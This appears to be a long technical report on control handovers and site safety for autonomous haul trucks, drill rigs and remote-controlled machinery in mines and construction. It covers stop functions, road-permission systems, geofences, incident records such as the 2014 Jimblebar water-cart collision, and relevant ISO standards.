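WorkSafe New Zealand recommends that all the controls on a remote be *deadman controls*, which keep a function running only while the operator holds them. If dirt jams the lever in place, this common safeguard fails because the handset keeps sending the command after the operator lets go.

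*Safety of machinery* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for wireless controls, distinguishes an *active stop*, in which the handset sends a stop signal, from a *passive stop*, in which the machine stops because valid signals no longer arrive. A passive stop protects against a flat battery or a lost link, but not against a jammed lever, because the handset is still sending valid signals.

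| Fault | Passive stop | Stop button on the same handset |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link or flat battery | Works after a short delay | The signal may not arrive, but the machine stops anyway |
| Jammed lever | Does not trigger | Works if the button and electronics still work |
| Handset electronics repeat an old command | Does not trigger if the signals still look valid | May fail |
| Power switch on the machine is stuck on | The machine may keep moving | The machine may keep moving |

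Failures like those in the last two rows have happened. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Unplanned movement of remote controlled mining machinery*, an older alert, describes cutting machines that started several functions when the operator selected one, because of a single electrical fault in the transmitter. International Coal News reported that a shuttle car kept driving because a contactor, an electrically operated power switch, had failed. All the car's circuits were already signalling a stop, so a second handset would not have helped.

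IEC requires a quick way to stop a handset transmitting, such as a power switch or a battery that can be removed without tools. An operator with a jammed lever could use this to cause a passive stop, but only if they had been trained to do so and had enough time.

The IEC standard also covers levers that are already stuck when communication begins. The receiver must ignore hazardous commands until it gets a *neutral frame*, a message that contains none. A handset with its lever stuck in forward could not send one, so the machine should stay still. This rule might have prevented an older incident reported by International Coal News, in which a roof bolter moved forward on restart because a switch was stuck. The rule would not stop a machine whose lever jammed after communication began.

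Some remote controls also have a tilt switch that stops the machine if the operator falls. The joint Australian and New Zealand standard quoted by International Coal News requires the machine to shut down if an operator using a portable remote falls or is disabled. The Government of British Columbia's *Remote controlled mobile equipment in mines* tells mines to test tilt switches and emergency shutoffs regularly. A tilt switch helps because an injured person may be unable to press a button, but it often relies on the same handset electronics and radio link as the remote's other functions.

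A more independent stop would use a separate device with its own radio signal, as Caterpillar's portable device for autonomous trucks does. A second person could carry it in case the operator is injured or too busy with a jammed control. It would also need its own way to cut the machine's power or apply the brakes. Otherwise, a stuck contactor could keep both devices from working.

### Braking against the driver

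Software can also override the driver of a staffed truck. In September, Hexagon (2026), which sells measurement and mine safety technology, launched a new version of its Vehicle Intervention System. Hexagon claims that the system can cut a truck's propulsion, apply its brakes, and enforce speed limits and following distances. If the system detects a critical fault in itself, it is supposed to bring the truck to a safe state.

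The announcement does not mention steering, so the driver presumably continues to steer while the software controls the speed for a few seconds. On a slippery ramp, hard braking could leave the driver with little ability to steer.

Hexagon describes the product as "Level 9", a term from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, an industry group. According to Hexagon (2026), the group's nine levels run from site design and operating procedures, through warnings, to automatic intervention. Level 9 intervenes when a driver has not responded properly to a Level 8 warning. Hexagon calls this the strongest layer of protection, but it is also the last, and a road layout that keeps vehicles apart would prevent the emergency.

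The University of Pretoria independently tested the system in a laboratory and on a proving ground, and Hexagon reports that it was the first Level 9 product for open-pit mines to pass. The test covers detection, tracking, warnings, intervention and compatibility with ISO 21815-2, a standard for connecting collision-avoidance equipment to a machine. This is better evidence than a sales demonstration, but the test examines basic functions before the system is integrated into a working fleet.

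In March, Hexagon described testing on integrated sites as the next step, but its September announcement includes no results from such testing. Hexagon says mines have used the system in production since 2018, but does not report how many collisions the system has prevented, how often it brakes unnecessarily or whether its braking has made trucks slide. Nothing published so far shows how much the new version reduces collisions at a working mine.

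The rate of false alarms is especially important. Suppose a mine has 50 trucks and each passes another vehicle 200 times a day. A system that braked wrongly in one pass out of 10,000 would cause one unnecessary stop a day. Each stop could surprise the driver behind, and drivers who experienced many might press the mine to turn the system off.

The case for intervention is still strong, because a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond to any warning. Deciding to brake is also simpler than working out where the driver wants to go, the task that caused the conflict for control in Chiou and colleagues' experiments. The software mainly has to assess distance, speed and each vehicle's path, although it must also allow trucks to approach excavators for loading.

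Returning control to the driver needs similar care. If the truck responded to the accelerator as soon as the road cleared, a driver still pressing the pedal could make it lurch forward. A safer design would ignore the pedal until the driver released it, much as a wireless receiver waits for a neutral frame.

According to Autonomy Global's *Hexagon’s Xwatch Safety Solutions and RodRadar Unveil Industry-First Safety-Grade System*, a system for construction excavators is designed to stop the machine before it strikes a buried pipe or cable, but the operator can override it. An operator might reasonably do this after digging by hand and finding that the radar had detected a rock. But an operator who has overridden several false alarms may also override a correct one and risk striking a gas pipe.

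## Permission to enter roads and work areas

Emergency and proximity stops act when machines are already dangerously close. A site keeps machines apart by controlling who may use each stretch of ground. This permission is transferred far more often than control authority. As an autonomous truck travels, it continually gains and gives up permission to use sections of road, while its automation keeps control authority.

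### Reserving the road ahead

A patent granted in 2004, *Permission system for controlling interaction between autonomous vehicles in mining operation*, describes one way to reserve road for a truck. The control centre divides the mine into zones and allocates them as follows:

1. It gives a truck exclusive use of the zone it is in, which no other autonomous vehicle may occupy.
2. It adds the next zone on the route as soon as that zone is free.
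3. It limits the truck's speed so that the truck can stop before the end of the last zone it holds. Each new zone raises the limit.
4. It releases the ground behind the truck, sometimes part of a zone at a time, so that traffic at an intersection does not wait longer than necessary.

A zone has to be wider than the truck, especially on sharp bends, where the body sweeps across more of the road. It may also need room for the truck to vary its path so that it doesn't wear ruts.

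A truck's speed limit must be low enough for it to stop within its reserved road. In the earlier dry-road example, the truck took 43 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so at that speed it needs at least 43 metres of reserved road ahead. If it has only 20 metres left, it must already have slowed to about 23 km/h. On the wet road in that example, a truck still using the dry-road limit would overrun its reservation by about 20 metres, possibly onto road reserved for another truck.

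A permission line also cannot stop a person from driving across it. The water cart driver can see the line on a screen, but the system does not steer or brake the cart. When a staffed vehicle crosses the line, the autonomous truck has to brake. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that this was the most common type of incident in the Western Australian summaries they reviewed.

### Bubbles, zones and locks

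Sites combine permission lines with other boundaries, and each has its own weakness.

| Boundary | Who or what sets it | Effect | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission line | Fleet control system | Reserves road for one autonomous truck | Staffed vehicles giving way |
| Safety bubble | Fleet control system, around a staffed vehicle | Keeps autonomous trucks away from the vehicle | An accurate position for the vehicle |
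| Avoidance zone | Mine planners or control room | Limits where automated machines work and who may enter | A digital boundary that matches the ground |
| Area lock | A crew, from a vehicle inside the area | Keeps autonomous trucks out while people work | The crew setting it correctly |

A safety bubble moves with the vehicle, so a surveyor who walks 50 metres away may no longer be protected. A lock covers a fixed area, so it suits work on foot better. The NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to assess controls on leaving an autonomous zone as well as on entering it, because the boundary has to keep machines in as well as people out.

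### One light vehicle's trip

Suppose an inspector needs to examine soft ground near an excavator. The trip described below is based on published guidance and ordinary good practice, and the details vary between mines.

Before reaching the gate, the inspector checks that the vehicle is broadcasting its position and that its screen shows the trucks. The inspector then asks the control room for permission to enter. Under Holmes Safety Association's *Autonomous Vehicles in Mining* (2023), the autonomous operator is the point of contact for anyone entering an active area, and trained staff help coordinate the entry. The controller finds the vehicle on the map and lets it in. A visitor whose vehicle has no tracking equipment would need an escort.

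Once inside, the inspector has permission to be in the area but has no road reserved. Under the mine's traffic rules, the inspector must give way to the trucks.

At the excavator, the inspector locks the work area from inside the vehicle. The inspector waits for any truck already in the area to leave, then confirms the lock with the control room before getting out of the vehicle. The lock doesn't affect the excavator, which a person operates, so the inspector also calls the operator.

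To leave, the inspector gets back into the vehicle before removing the lock, because unlocking first would let trucks in while the inspector was still on foot. The tracking equipment stays on until the vehicle is outside the gate, because switching it off would remove the bubble. Finally, the inspector reports leaving so that the control room does not keep the ground closed unnecessarily.

A rescue crew may not have time to complete the usual entry procedure. The Department of Mines and Petroleum therefore asks mines to have emergency procedures for isolating all or part of the autonomous area and shutting down the machines. Someone from the autonomous mining team should brief the rescuers and may have to escort them. The Holmes Safety Association also tells workers to study the barriers while the area is idle, so they know how to get through one in an emergency.

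### The turning loop and the water cart

On 16 August 2014, autonomous trucks were hauling waste on night shift at an open pit in Western Australia, which PACE Today's *The be all and end all* identifies as BHP's Jimblebar mine. The control system contained a new intersection and a loop where trucks could turn to get under an excavator's bucket. The mine had released the loop for use in the system, but had not marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for.

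The control room operator directed a truck to turn right into the loop. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck would turn, recognised the truck's path too late and tried to swerve clear. The collision caused the driver minor injuries and significantly damaged the truck, according to WorkSafe WA.

The truck was following a valid route on its map, but the driver had no sign of an intersection on the ground and little reason to expect an oncoming truck to turn across the road.

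The water cart had a display that showed the driver the truck's intended path. It did not prevent the collision because it relied on the driver to look at it, understand it and act in time. WorkSafe WA concluded that the driver was "not fully aware" of the path, but this does not explain why. The driver may not have looked at the screen or may have misread it, or the path may have appeared only a few seconds before the turn. A marked intersection would at least have given the driver a reason to check the screen.

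The truck's sensors were also a weak backup, because an oncoming vehicle in the opposite lane is normal traffic and becomes an obstacle only when the truck's route crosses that lane. At about 40 km/h, the truck could not stop in time once it detected the water cart.

With the delay and dry-road braking of the earlier example, the truck would take 5.8 seconds to stop. A water cart travelling at 30 km/h would cover 49 metres in that time. To stop before they met, the truck would therefore have to detect the conflict when the two vehicles were about 92 metres apart. If the truck had slowed to 15 km/h for the turn, about 40 metres would have been enough. The water cart's speed is an assumption, but a lower speed limit at the intersection would have helped in any case.

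The release of the loop is more to blame than any lapse in the driver's attention. WorkSafe WA found that the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system was inadequate. A safer process would keep trucks out of a new intersection until someone in the pit had confirmed the markings and the control room had told every driver in the area about it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, published the following year, calls for changes to system design or configuration to be approved beforehand and recorded.

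### Drivers looking at the screen

Other incidents reprinted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that looking at the display can itself be a problem. In December 2014, a light vehicle driver was concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats when the vehicle's boundary crossed an autonomous truck's lane. In January 2015, another driver saw a truck's lights near an intersection and looked for its permission line on the screen. The line was not visible, so the driver zoomed out, then saw the truck's headlights turning towards the vehicle.

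In June 2019, glare from a lighting tower made it hard for a water cart driver to see an intersection. The driver checked the map, misread a truck's position and stopped three metres from the truck. The map was most useful when the driver could not see the road, but that was also when a mistake in reading it was hardest to catch.

A screen close to the driver's line of sight would help, as would a display that zoomed automatically to show an approaching truck's whole path. An audible warning that a truck was about to turn across the road would alert drivers even when they were not looking down at the screen. It would have to ignore trucks that were only passing, or it would sound constantly.

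Better information would not prevent every incident. In January 2018, a truck was turning right at an intersection when a light vehicle failed to give way and passed less than ten metres in front of it. The light vehicle's driver did not stop or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to brake. The truck did brake, but it might have kept sliding if the road had been slippery.

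### Unlocked areas and a misplaced boundary

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 safety-related incidents at a Western Australian mine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote their finding that the driverless trucks stayed out of locked work areas but entered areas where people in light vehicles had forgotten to set the lock or not engaged the button properly.

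Forgetting to lock a work area is dangerous because the area is open to trucks by default. If areas were closed by default, forgetting to open one would delay a truck instead of sending it towards people. But trucks may need to enter a loading area every few minutes, so the mine would lose production. As a compromise, fleet control could lock the area automatically when a light vehicle stops there for more than 30 seconds, and keep it locked until the crew releases it.

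Pressing the button may fail to set the lock, so the screen should change only after the lock has taken effect, like a drill rig's mode light. Otherwise, a crew could get out of the vehicle thinking the lock is on when it is not.

The same study found that trucks still tipped their loads against a red light after automation. Controllers who tipped a load remotely could override the truck without checking the signal. Linking the signal to the tipping command would catch this mistake, but the mine would need another procedure for a faulty light.

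Bad input can also send a machine into the wrong area. On 27 May 2018, a mine updated the digital boundary for an autonomous drill rig so that the rig could move to another part of the drilling pattern. The new boundary was wrong, and the rig crossed a line of cones into an area where a staffed rig was operating. Workers saw it behind the staffed rig and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away.

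At Jimblebar, the system contained an intersection that nobody had marked on the ground. In the drill incident, the digital boundary was in the wrong place, although the cones were correctly placed. The autonomous rig could not use the cones to correct its map, so safety depended on workers noticing the rig. They had more time than they would have had with a truck, because a rig at 2 km/h takes 27 seconds to cover 15 metres, whereas a truck at 40 km/h takes less than 1.5 seconds.

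Onboard sensors might have stopped the rig, but they don't prevent every collision. In October 2018, another autonomous rig travelling to a new drilling pattern hit a parked light vehicle. A better safeguard against a bad boundary would be for someone to take a positioning device to the cones before the rig moves and compare their coordinates with the new boundary. This would delay every relocation, but it could catch an error of a few metres, which is hard to see on a control room map of the whole pit.

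People also enter closed areas without permission on sites where every vehicle has a driver. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who saw an empty truck pass through a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could go in for a brief inspection. They entered without following the entry procedure and, as they left by a ramp, collided with a loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h. A digital lock would help on such a site only if the truck's driver could see it and obeyed it, or if the truck enforced it.

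### Boundaries that change with conditions

A *geofence* is a virtual boundary that a control system can use to restrict movement. In *Enforcing Geofences for Managing Automated Transportation Risks in Production Sites*, reprinted in the SUCCESS Project Team's final report, Javed, Ul Muram, Fattouh and Punnekkat propose four kinds for Volvo's quarry:

- **Static** geofences surround fixed places, such as a loading point or a store of dangerous materials.
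- **Dynamic** geofences move or change with conditions. For example, the boundary around a hauler might grow when its obstacle sensor fails.
- **Periodic** geofences apply at set times, such as after the end of the working day, when haulers may go only to their parking places.
- **Conditional** geofences allow movement if a requirement is met. When a path is blocked, a hauler might have to wait for a human-driven machine and follow it along a new route.

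The researchers first looked for hazards with two older methods. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines how an operation could deviate from its design. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers turned the results into safety requirements and programmed them into Volvo's training simulators, which they had adapted to represent the quarry.

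One loading example has three haulers. While H1 is at the loading point, H2 reaches a sensor at the entrance and receives a command to queue. When H1 is full, the server sends it a command to leave. H2 may then enter at no more than 20 km/h, and H3 takes its place in the queue. H2 must stand still at the loading point. If it is badly positioned, it has to leave and approach again so that the rocks land in its body.

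If the server connection fails, the speed limit at the entrance is zero, so a hauler that has received no permission stays out. This is the opposite of the unlocked work areas at the Western Australian mine. The rule still depends on the hauler being able to determine its position and having working brakes.

Changing geofences during operation also creates the message problems found in the quarry's handover protocol. If a new boundary reaches one hauler late, that hauler may keep using the old one while fleet control treats the area as closed. Each machine should confirm the new boundary before anyone relies on it.

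Another proposed response is to order haulers out of an area when a path becomes unsafe. This makes sense if the danger is falling rock. But if people are on foot nearby, a hauler standing at the loading point could start moving towards them, so it might be safer to leave it where it is.

The researchers report that their simulations met coarse requirements for accuracy and precision, but they had not yet tested the geofences on real machines. They give no collision counts or comparison with fixed boundaries. The work shows how to specify changing boundaries, but not how much safer they would make a quarry.

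### VTT's work on mixed traffic

In *New Safety Concepts for Autonomous Mobile Machines*, VTT researchers Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues (2021) compared safety standards and existing approaches for sites that autonomous machines share with people and staffed machines. They found that most sites need a combination of traffic rules, isolated areas and safe separation distances.

Machines isolated from people can travel faster because they do not have to detect an unknown person in time to stop. Access controls and fleet management can also reach performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for safety functions in machinery. Sensors on the machine are necessary when someone appears unexpectedly, but in 2021 the accepted detection range for safety sensors was only four metres. Rain, fog, corners and large objects can hide people. A moving machine also wobbles, so its sensors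 cannot point too close to the ground and may miss someone lying there.

Malm and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a container terminal. The table adds stopping distances, assuming a half-second delay and braking of 2 m/s².

| Area | Who is usually there | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating area 1 | Almost always only autonomous vehicles | 5 m/s | 8.8 m |
| Transfer area 2 | Almost always only autonomous vehicles | 7 m/s | 15.8 m |
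| Operating area 3 | Autonomous vehicles, staffed machines and people | 2.5 m/s | 2.8 m |

Only the vehicles in area 3 could stop within four metres. People there must still keep to marked walkways, and staffed machines must stay in their own lanes. If someone enters area 1, that area and the transfer area both switch from automated to manual mode.

ISO 17757 requires people and machines in an autonomous area to be monitored, or escorted by a monitored person or vehicle, unless the risk assessment leads to another solution. *Industrial mixed fleets* (2024), a VTT study of three industrial cases, recommends tracking people and every machine, including those with drivers. Fleet control could then route machines around one another, warn of impending collisions and slow machines automatically. The study gathered ideas for managing mixed fleets but did not measure whether they reduce accidents.

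Sites can also choose who grants permission. For autonomous trains in industrial areas with only partial access restrictions, Tiusanen (2023) considered a fixed local permit, a local permit that can change, and a permit set by the rail yard's traffic control. A fixed permit is simple but makes it hard to accommodate unexpected visitors. Traffic control can account for other traffic if someone reports it.

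### Construction sites and people without tags

An access road on a construction site may become a trench the next day. A planner can redraw the digital boundary in minutes, but someone also has to move the fence, check the new line and tell every crew. Automated machines should therefore lose permission to use an area when its layout changes, and regain it only after someone checks the area on the ground. If the old permission continued until someone reported a problem, the drill boundary error could happen again.

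People on foot are harder to protect if they carry no tracking device. Fleet control cannot set a safety zone around a worker who does not appear on its map. An excavator's sensors might detect the worker, but they could miss someone kneeling in a trench or standing behind a pile of pipes.

Issuing tags would help, but would not justify treating a space as empty because no tag is detected there. Suppose 60 people each enter the site four times a day, and one entry in 1,000 involves a missing or broken tag. An untracked person would enter about once every four working days. A gate that opened only for a working tag would catch many of these cases, as long as people could not walk round the fence.

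Contractors could instead separate people and machines by time. An automated excavator might dig for two hours inside a fenced area, then shut down while pipe layers work there. Before restarting it, the crew would count everyone out and check that the trench still matched the digital plan. Each changeover takes time, but the machine does not have to recognise every person in every posture. This approach suits long stretches of digging better than jobs in which a worker has to check the trench every few minutes.

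### Full separation or close mixed working

The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends separating autonomous fleets from staffed operations where possible, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. The case for separate roads is strong on fast haul roads, because a light-vehicle driver who is kept off them cannot misread a permission line and turn in front of a truck. That risk remains at the points where the two roads have to meet.

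People and machines cannot be completely separated, however. Malm, Tiusanen and Berger (2024), in *EU safety regulations and standards for autonomous mobile machinery*, point out that a site with no people near its machines can be safe in the ideal case, but people sometimes have to go in. A fence also doesn't protect someone already inside it, such as the excavator operator at Wilpinjong, and navigation errors can send a machine through a fence.

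Closing an area for every visit can lose a lot of working time. If people entered a loading area 20 times in a 12-hour shift and each visit closed it for ten minutes, the area would be shut for 28% of the shift. Dividing it into four independent sections and closing only the one being visited could cut the lost capacity to about 7%, if trucks could use the other three. But more sections would mean more boundaries to draw, mark and check, and trucks might have to queue if the only road ran through the closed section.

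Mixed working avoids many of these closures but requires lower speeds, reliable tracking and sensors that can detect people in poor conditions. A haul truck that slowed to 9 km/h wherever a person might appear would be much less useful on a long road, but that speed might be acceptable in a small yard where people and machines constantly need to work together.

For most mines, it makes sense to keep people off the fast roads, close work areas before anyone gets out of a vehicle, and let staffed and autonomous machines work close together only at speeds that allow the autonomous machines to stop within the proven range of their sensors. Loading needs an exception because a staffed excavator has to work within reach of autonomous trucks, but the loading area should still close before the excavator's operator climbs down.

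## How often transfers fail and what the records can show

Forgotten locks, unexpected restarts and accidental mode changes have led to incidents, but individual cases cannot show how often these failures occur. Much of the public evidence comes from Western Australia, where the mines regulator published short summaries of incidents that companies reported to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 that involved automated machines. Of these, 53 involved haul trucks and eight involved drill rigs.

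### The 53 truck incidents

In 18 of the truck incidents, a staffed vehicle crossed an autonomous truck's permission line and made the truck brake. Seven of these ended in a collision. Ten trucks lost traction on wet roads, and two of them hit another driverless truck. Failed mechanical or electrical parts caused another ten incidents. A few incidents were unrelated to automation, such as a lightning strike that made a tyre explode.

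Very few of the 53 incidents were transfers of control authority. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not sort the incidents this way, but their descriptions allow a rough count.

| What counts as a failed transfer | Incidents | Share of the 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Control authority changed hands, or a crew was trying to take it over | 3 | 6% |
| The same, plus one parking error after a takeover and one reported restart after a lost link | 5 | 9% |
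| The same, plus staffed vehicles entering road reserved for a truck | 23 | 43% |

The three strict cases are the accidental switch to manual in 2014, the recovery collision of October 2018 and the boarding near miss of December 2019. In the bottom row, permission to use a road also counts as something that can be transferred, although nobody took over the driving in those 18 incidents. An engineer designing a mode switch needs the strict count, but a mine manager deciding where to spend money should probably worry more about the 18 road-permission incidents.

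All three totals could be too low because the categories and cases in the review cover at most 47 of the 53 incidents, and some of those are only mentioned. Reclassifying one incident would also change the strict count by a third.

### Jimblebar before and after automation

Automation could make haulage safer overall even if some transfers fail. The evidence most often cited for this is Pascoe and colleagues' study of 998 truck incidents at a mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as BHP's Jimblebar. The incidents came from the mine's own safety database. Pascoe, who has worked on running autonomous haulage systems, classified them from their written descriptions.

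The mine's truck incident rate fell by more than 90%, from 589 per million hours driven in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018. It first rose by almost half, to 858 in 2015, the first year of the transition, then fell to 724 in 2016 and 540 in 2017. Nearly all of the net fall came in 2018.

These yearly rates conflict with other figures in the same paper. Over the whole period, Pascoe and colleagues report an average of 968 incidents per million hours for staffed trucks, 866 for driverless trucks and 921 for both together. All three averages are above the highest yearly rate, 858, but an average cannot be higher than every rate that goes into it. The averages fit the paper's total of just over a million truck-hours, so the yearly rates seem more doubtful. Going by the averages, driverless trucks had only about 10% fewer incidents per hour than staffed trucks.

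The two fleets also had different kinds of incident. Of the 432 driverless incidents, 190 were lane breaches and 135 were detections of a possible collision. An autonomous truck's control system can detect every lane breach, but a driver who drifts over the edge of a lane and steers back is unlikely to report it, so the records probably make the driverless fleet look worse than it was.

The difference in injuries is much clearer. Drivers' injuries made up 136 of the 566 incidents with staffed trucks, many of them to backs, shoulders and necks. The driverless trucks had three injuries, all to technicians. The hours implied by the averages give rates of about 233 injuries per million truck-hours for staffed trucks and six for driverless ones. One technician, who had been having trouble changing a truck's mode, put a hand into a spinning lidar sensor that appeared to be still.

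Jimblebar also expanded during those years, so the trucks drove more hours. In the early stages, a truck reaching a 20 km/h zone would brake at once from 60 km/h, which could take it out of its lane. After the water cart collision of 2014, the industry introduced software that predicts where staffed vehicles are heading. The later figures therefore reflect a more mature system as well as the removal of drivers.

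BHP has since published its own comparisons, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote. The company reported 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without autonomous trucks. It also reported that events that could have killed someone fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore division between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. BHP credits technology for part of that fall, but the technology included an anti-collision programme as well as driverless trucks.

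### Rio Tinto's near misses

Rio Tinto compared its own sites and found about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck-hours at sites with autonomous haulage and 2.76 at sites where people drove. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that Australian sites may differ from the others in more than automation. Road design, training and reporting habits could each explain part of the tenfold gap. But the real gap could be wider if the sites with human drivers depended more on drivers to report their own near misses.

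Rio Tinto's rate for autonomous sites is also about 3,000 times lower than the average for driverless trucks at Jimblebar. Rio Tinto counted only near misses that could have been collisions, while the Jimblebar study counted everything from a lane breach to ore tipped on the wrong pile, so the gap does not measure a difference in danger. Rates like these are useful only for comparing fleets that count the same events in the same way.

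Together, the figures support the view that removing drivers has made haulage safer, mainly because nobody is in the truck to be hurt. They provide little evidence about the safety of people who still have to climb aboard.

### Incidents per hour and per transfer

To measure the risk of a transfer, a mine would have to divide the number of failed transfers by the total number of transfers. Neither the regulator's summaries nor the Jimblebar and Rio Tinto figures include that total. Companies tend to announce the tonnes their trucks have moved instead, as Volvo has done (Cassels, 2026, *Volvo crosses 3M tonnes of autonomous haulage*).

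In an invented example, a mine has 50 autonomous trucks that each run for 6,000 hours a year, or 300,000 truck-hours in total. If three transfers a year go wrong, the failure rate is ten per million truck-hours, regardless of how many transfers take place.

| Average time between transfers, per truck | Transfers a year | Failures per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 hours | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
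| 10 hours | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the middle row is correct and each transfer takes 15 minutes. Transfers then take up 750 hours a year, or 0.25% of the trucks' running time, and fail at a rate of 4,000 per million hours spent on them. If the mine has 30 other truck incidents a year, the rate for the rest of the running time is about 100 incidents per million hours. An hour of transfers is therefore about 40 times as likely to produce an incident as any other hour, although transfers cause only one incident in 11. A technician who carries out 500 transfers a year can expect a failure about every two years.

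The failure rate per truck-hour can also fall while each transfer becomes more likely to fail. Suppose better automation halves the number of transfers to 1,500 and failures drop from three to two. The rate per truck-hour falls by a third, but each transfer is a third more likely to fail. This could easily happen if crews took over so seldom that they lost practice.

Even a mine that counted its transfers would need a lot of them to estimate its failure rate precisely. Three failures in a year are consistent with a long-term average of anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly nine a year. A year with 3,000 transfers and no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. To show that it was below one in 10,000, the mine would need about 30,000 transfers in a row without a failure, which would take ten years at that pace. Several mines could reach that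 number sooner by pooling their counts, provided they used similar equipment and the same definitions.

Agreeing on definitions would take some work. Pascoe (2023) lists clearing a detected object among the remaining human tasks. This can set a stopped truck moving without giving anyone the right to drive. Such interventions may be frequent. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a couple of trucks "foiled simply by rough roads" during a single visit to a Rio Tinto site. A mine would do best to count these interventions separately from changes of mode. The control system has to register both to act on them, so counting them should take little extra work.

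### What gets left out

The Jimblebar mine alone had 432 driverless incidents in five financial years, while the regulator's summaries for the whole state contain 53 truck incidents in more than 11 years. Most incidents evidently never appear in those summaries, because companies have to report only certain kinds of event. A failed transfer that leaves a truck standing safely in the road is unlikely to be reportable.

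A search of a company's own database can also miss incidents. When Pascoe searched Jimblebar's records for health and safety events, he could not find some truck incidents he already knew about. Staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under "financial" impact, perhaps because they saw damage to a truck with nobody in it as a financial loss, and he found them only after widening the search. Comparing the two fleets on safety entries alone would have made the driverless trucks look much better.

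Some incidents are known only because a machine recorded them. For example, replays of a truck's data showed that a light vehicle had cut in front of the truck in January 2018. A person who boards the wrong truck and climbs down again without reporting it may leave no record.

The incidents that do become public are often hard to classify. The regulator's summary of the Christmas Creek collision, for example, is a single sentence that leaves out the reported loss of communications. Summaries of drill rig collisions typically leave out why the rig's obstacle detection failed. Some of the 53 truck incidents may therefore have begun with a bad transfer that readers can't identify from the summaries.

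### Records from other places and later years

Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports internationally and found detailed ones only in Australia, where most autonomous trucks were operating at the time. In 2022, the trade magazine MINE counted 25 mines with autonomous trucks in Australia and 19 elsewhere, with only 69 trucks in China. China has since overtaken Australia, and CiDi alone has vehicles at about 30 sites, mostly in China, according to Nordqvist. The Western Australian summaries don't cover the trucks in China, where mines may use different equipment, staffing and rules for entering a work area.

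Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 US mining incidents from 2010 to 2020. They found 76 that seemed to involve automation, but some turned out to be unrelated and none involved automated mining equipment. In most of the 76, they report, someone switched a machine between manual and automatic by accident or did not know which mode it was in. The equipment included conveyors, automatic doors and machines that stack pallets, and some people broke arms or legs. This suggests that mode errors are an old problem in mines and are not limited to driverless haulage. However, neither of the two cases they describe, a welder's flash burn and a blow from a swinging switch box, is a clear example of a mode error.

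More recent regulators' publications add little about transfers. WorkSafe WA's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) concentrates on traffic. Its examples, collected in *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, are a sentence or two each, and none mentions an autonomous truck. The regulator chose them to illustrate common problems, so the omission does not mean that driverless trucks had few incidents that month.

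The state's quarterly statistics give a rate of 6.2 injuries per million hours worked in iron ore mining for January to March 2025 (WorkSafe WA, 2026). The boarding near miss of 2019 would not have changed such a rate, because nobody was hurt. Automation also removes drivers' hours from the calculation, so the rate could rise even if the number of injuries fell.

British Columbia publishes weekly incident lists that label some entries "Autonomous", but autonomous trucks also appear under other labels. A September 2025 list uses "Autonomous" for an empty truck that veered on its route. A month earlier, the province used "Out of Control" for an autonomous truck that slid about 38 metres into the opposite lane. In October, it used "Fire" for a truck on which a fault led to the discovery of a fire. Someone had shut that truck down remotely, which is the part that bears on control, but the entry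 mentions it only in passing. Anyone compiling a total would have to read every entry.

In Chile, a union publicised two accidents at Escondida in August 2025. Besides the collision with a shovel, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* mentions an autonomous truck that overturned the week before. The union has often criticised BHP and has reasons to draw attention to accidents, while the company has reasons to play them down, so an independent regulator's account would be more reliable than either of theirs.

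Transfer failures are even harder to assess in construction, because these collections come mostly from mining regulators and companies and don't cover automated excavators on building sites. The Western Australian counts are a poor substitute for construction data, since more than half of the 53 incidents were encroachments on haul roads or slides on wet ones. On a building site, the most useful transfers to count may be those between an excavator's software and the operator in its cab, which can happen many times an hour and usually involve no reportable incident.

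## Standards and laws on who must be in charge

Mines that want to pool their counts of failed transfers must first agree on what each mode means. Two international standards supply some of the definitions. ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines, and ISO 15817 (*Earth-moving machinery*, 2012) covers remote control. Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

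### Two standards for one machine

ISO 15817 and ISO 17757 both apply to a dozer that works alone between periods of remote driving. ISO 17757 covers remote control only where it forms part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, according to ISO's summary of the standard. The dozer's remote control is part of such a system, so ISO 17757 applies to the system as a whole. ISO 15817 does not apply to control systems that let a machine work without an operator, but it remains the standard to consult on the dozer's remote controls.

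ISO 15817 has several rules that bear on a transfer:

- If a person can also drive the machine directly, it must have a switch that selects between direct and remote control.
- Only one remote control box at a time may command movement, though other devices may still stop the machine.
- Before wireless operation starts, a light, alarm or similar signal must identify the machine that will respond.
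- If the signal fails, powered movement stops, and the machine can move again only after the operator deliberately resets it.

The identification rule would help if a corrupted digit connected the operator to the wrong hauler, a fault that Baumgart and colleagues feared at Volvo's quarry. A light on that hauler would warn the operator and any technician working on the machine, if they saw it.

The rule about one control box would not have prevented the quarry's other fault, the late "Take Control Back" message. Only one handheld unit was connected during that exchange, and the competing controller was fleet control, which is not a remote control box. A hauler could therefore meet the rule and still stop responding to its operator's commands.

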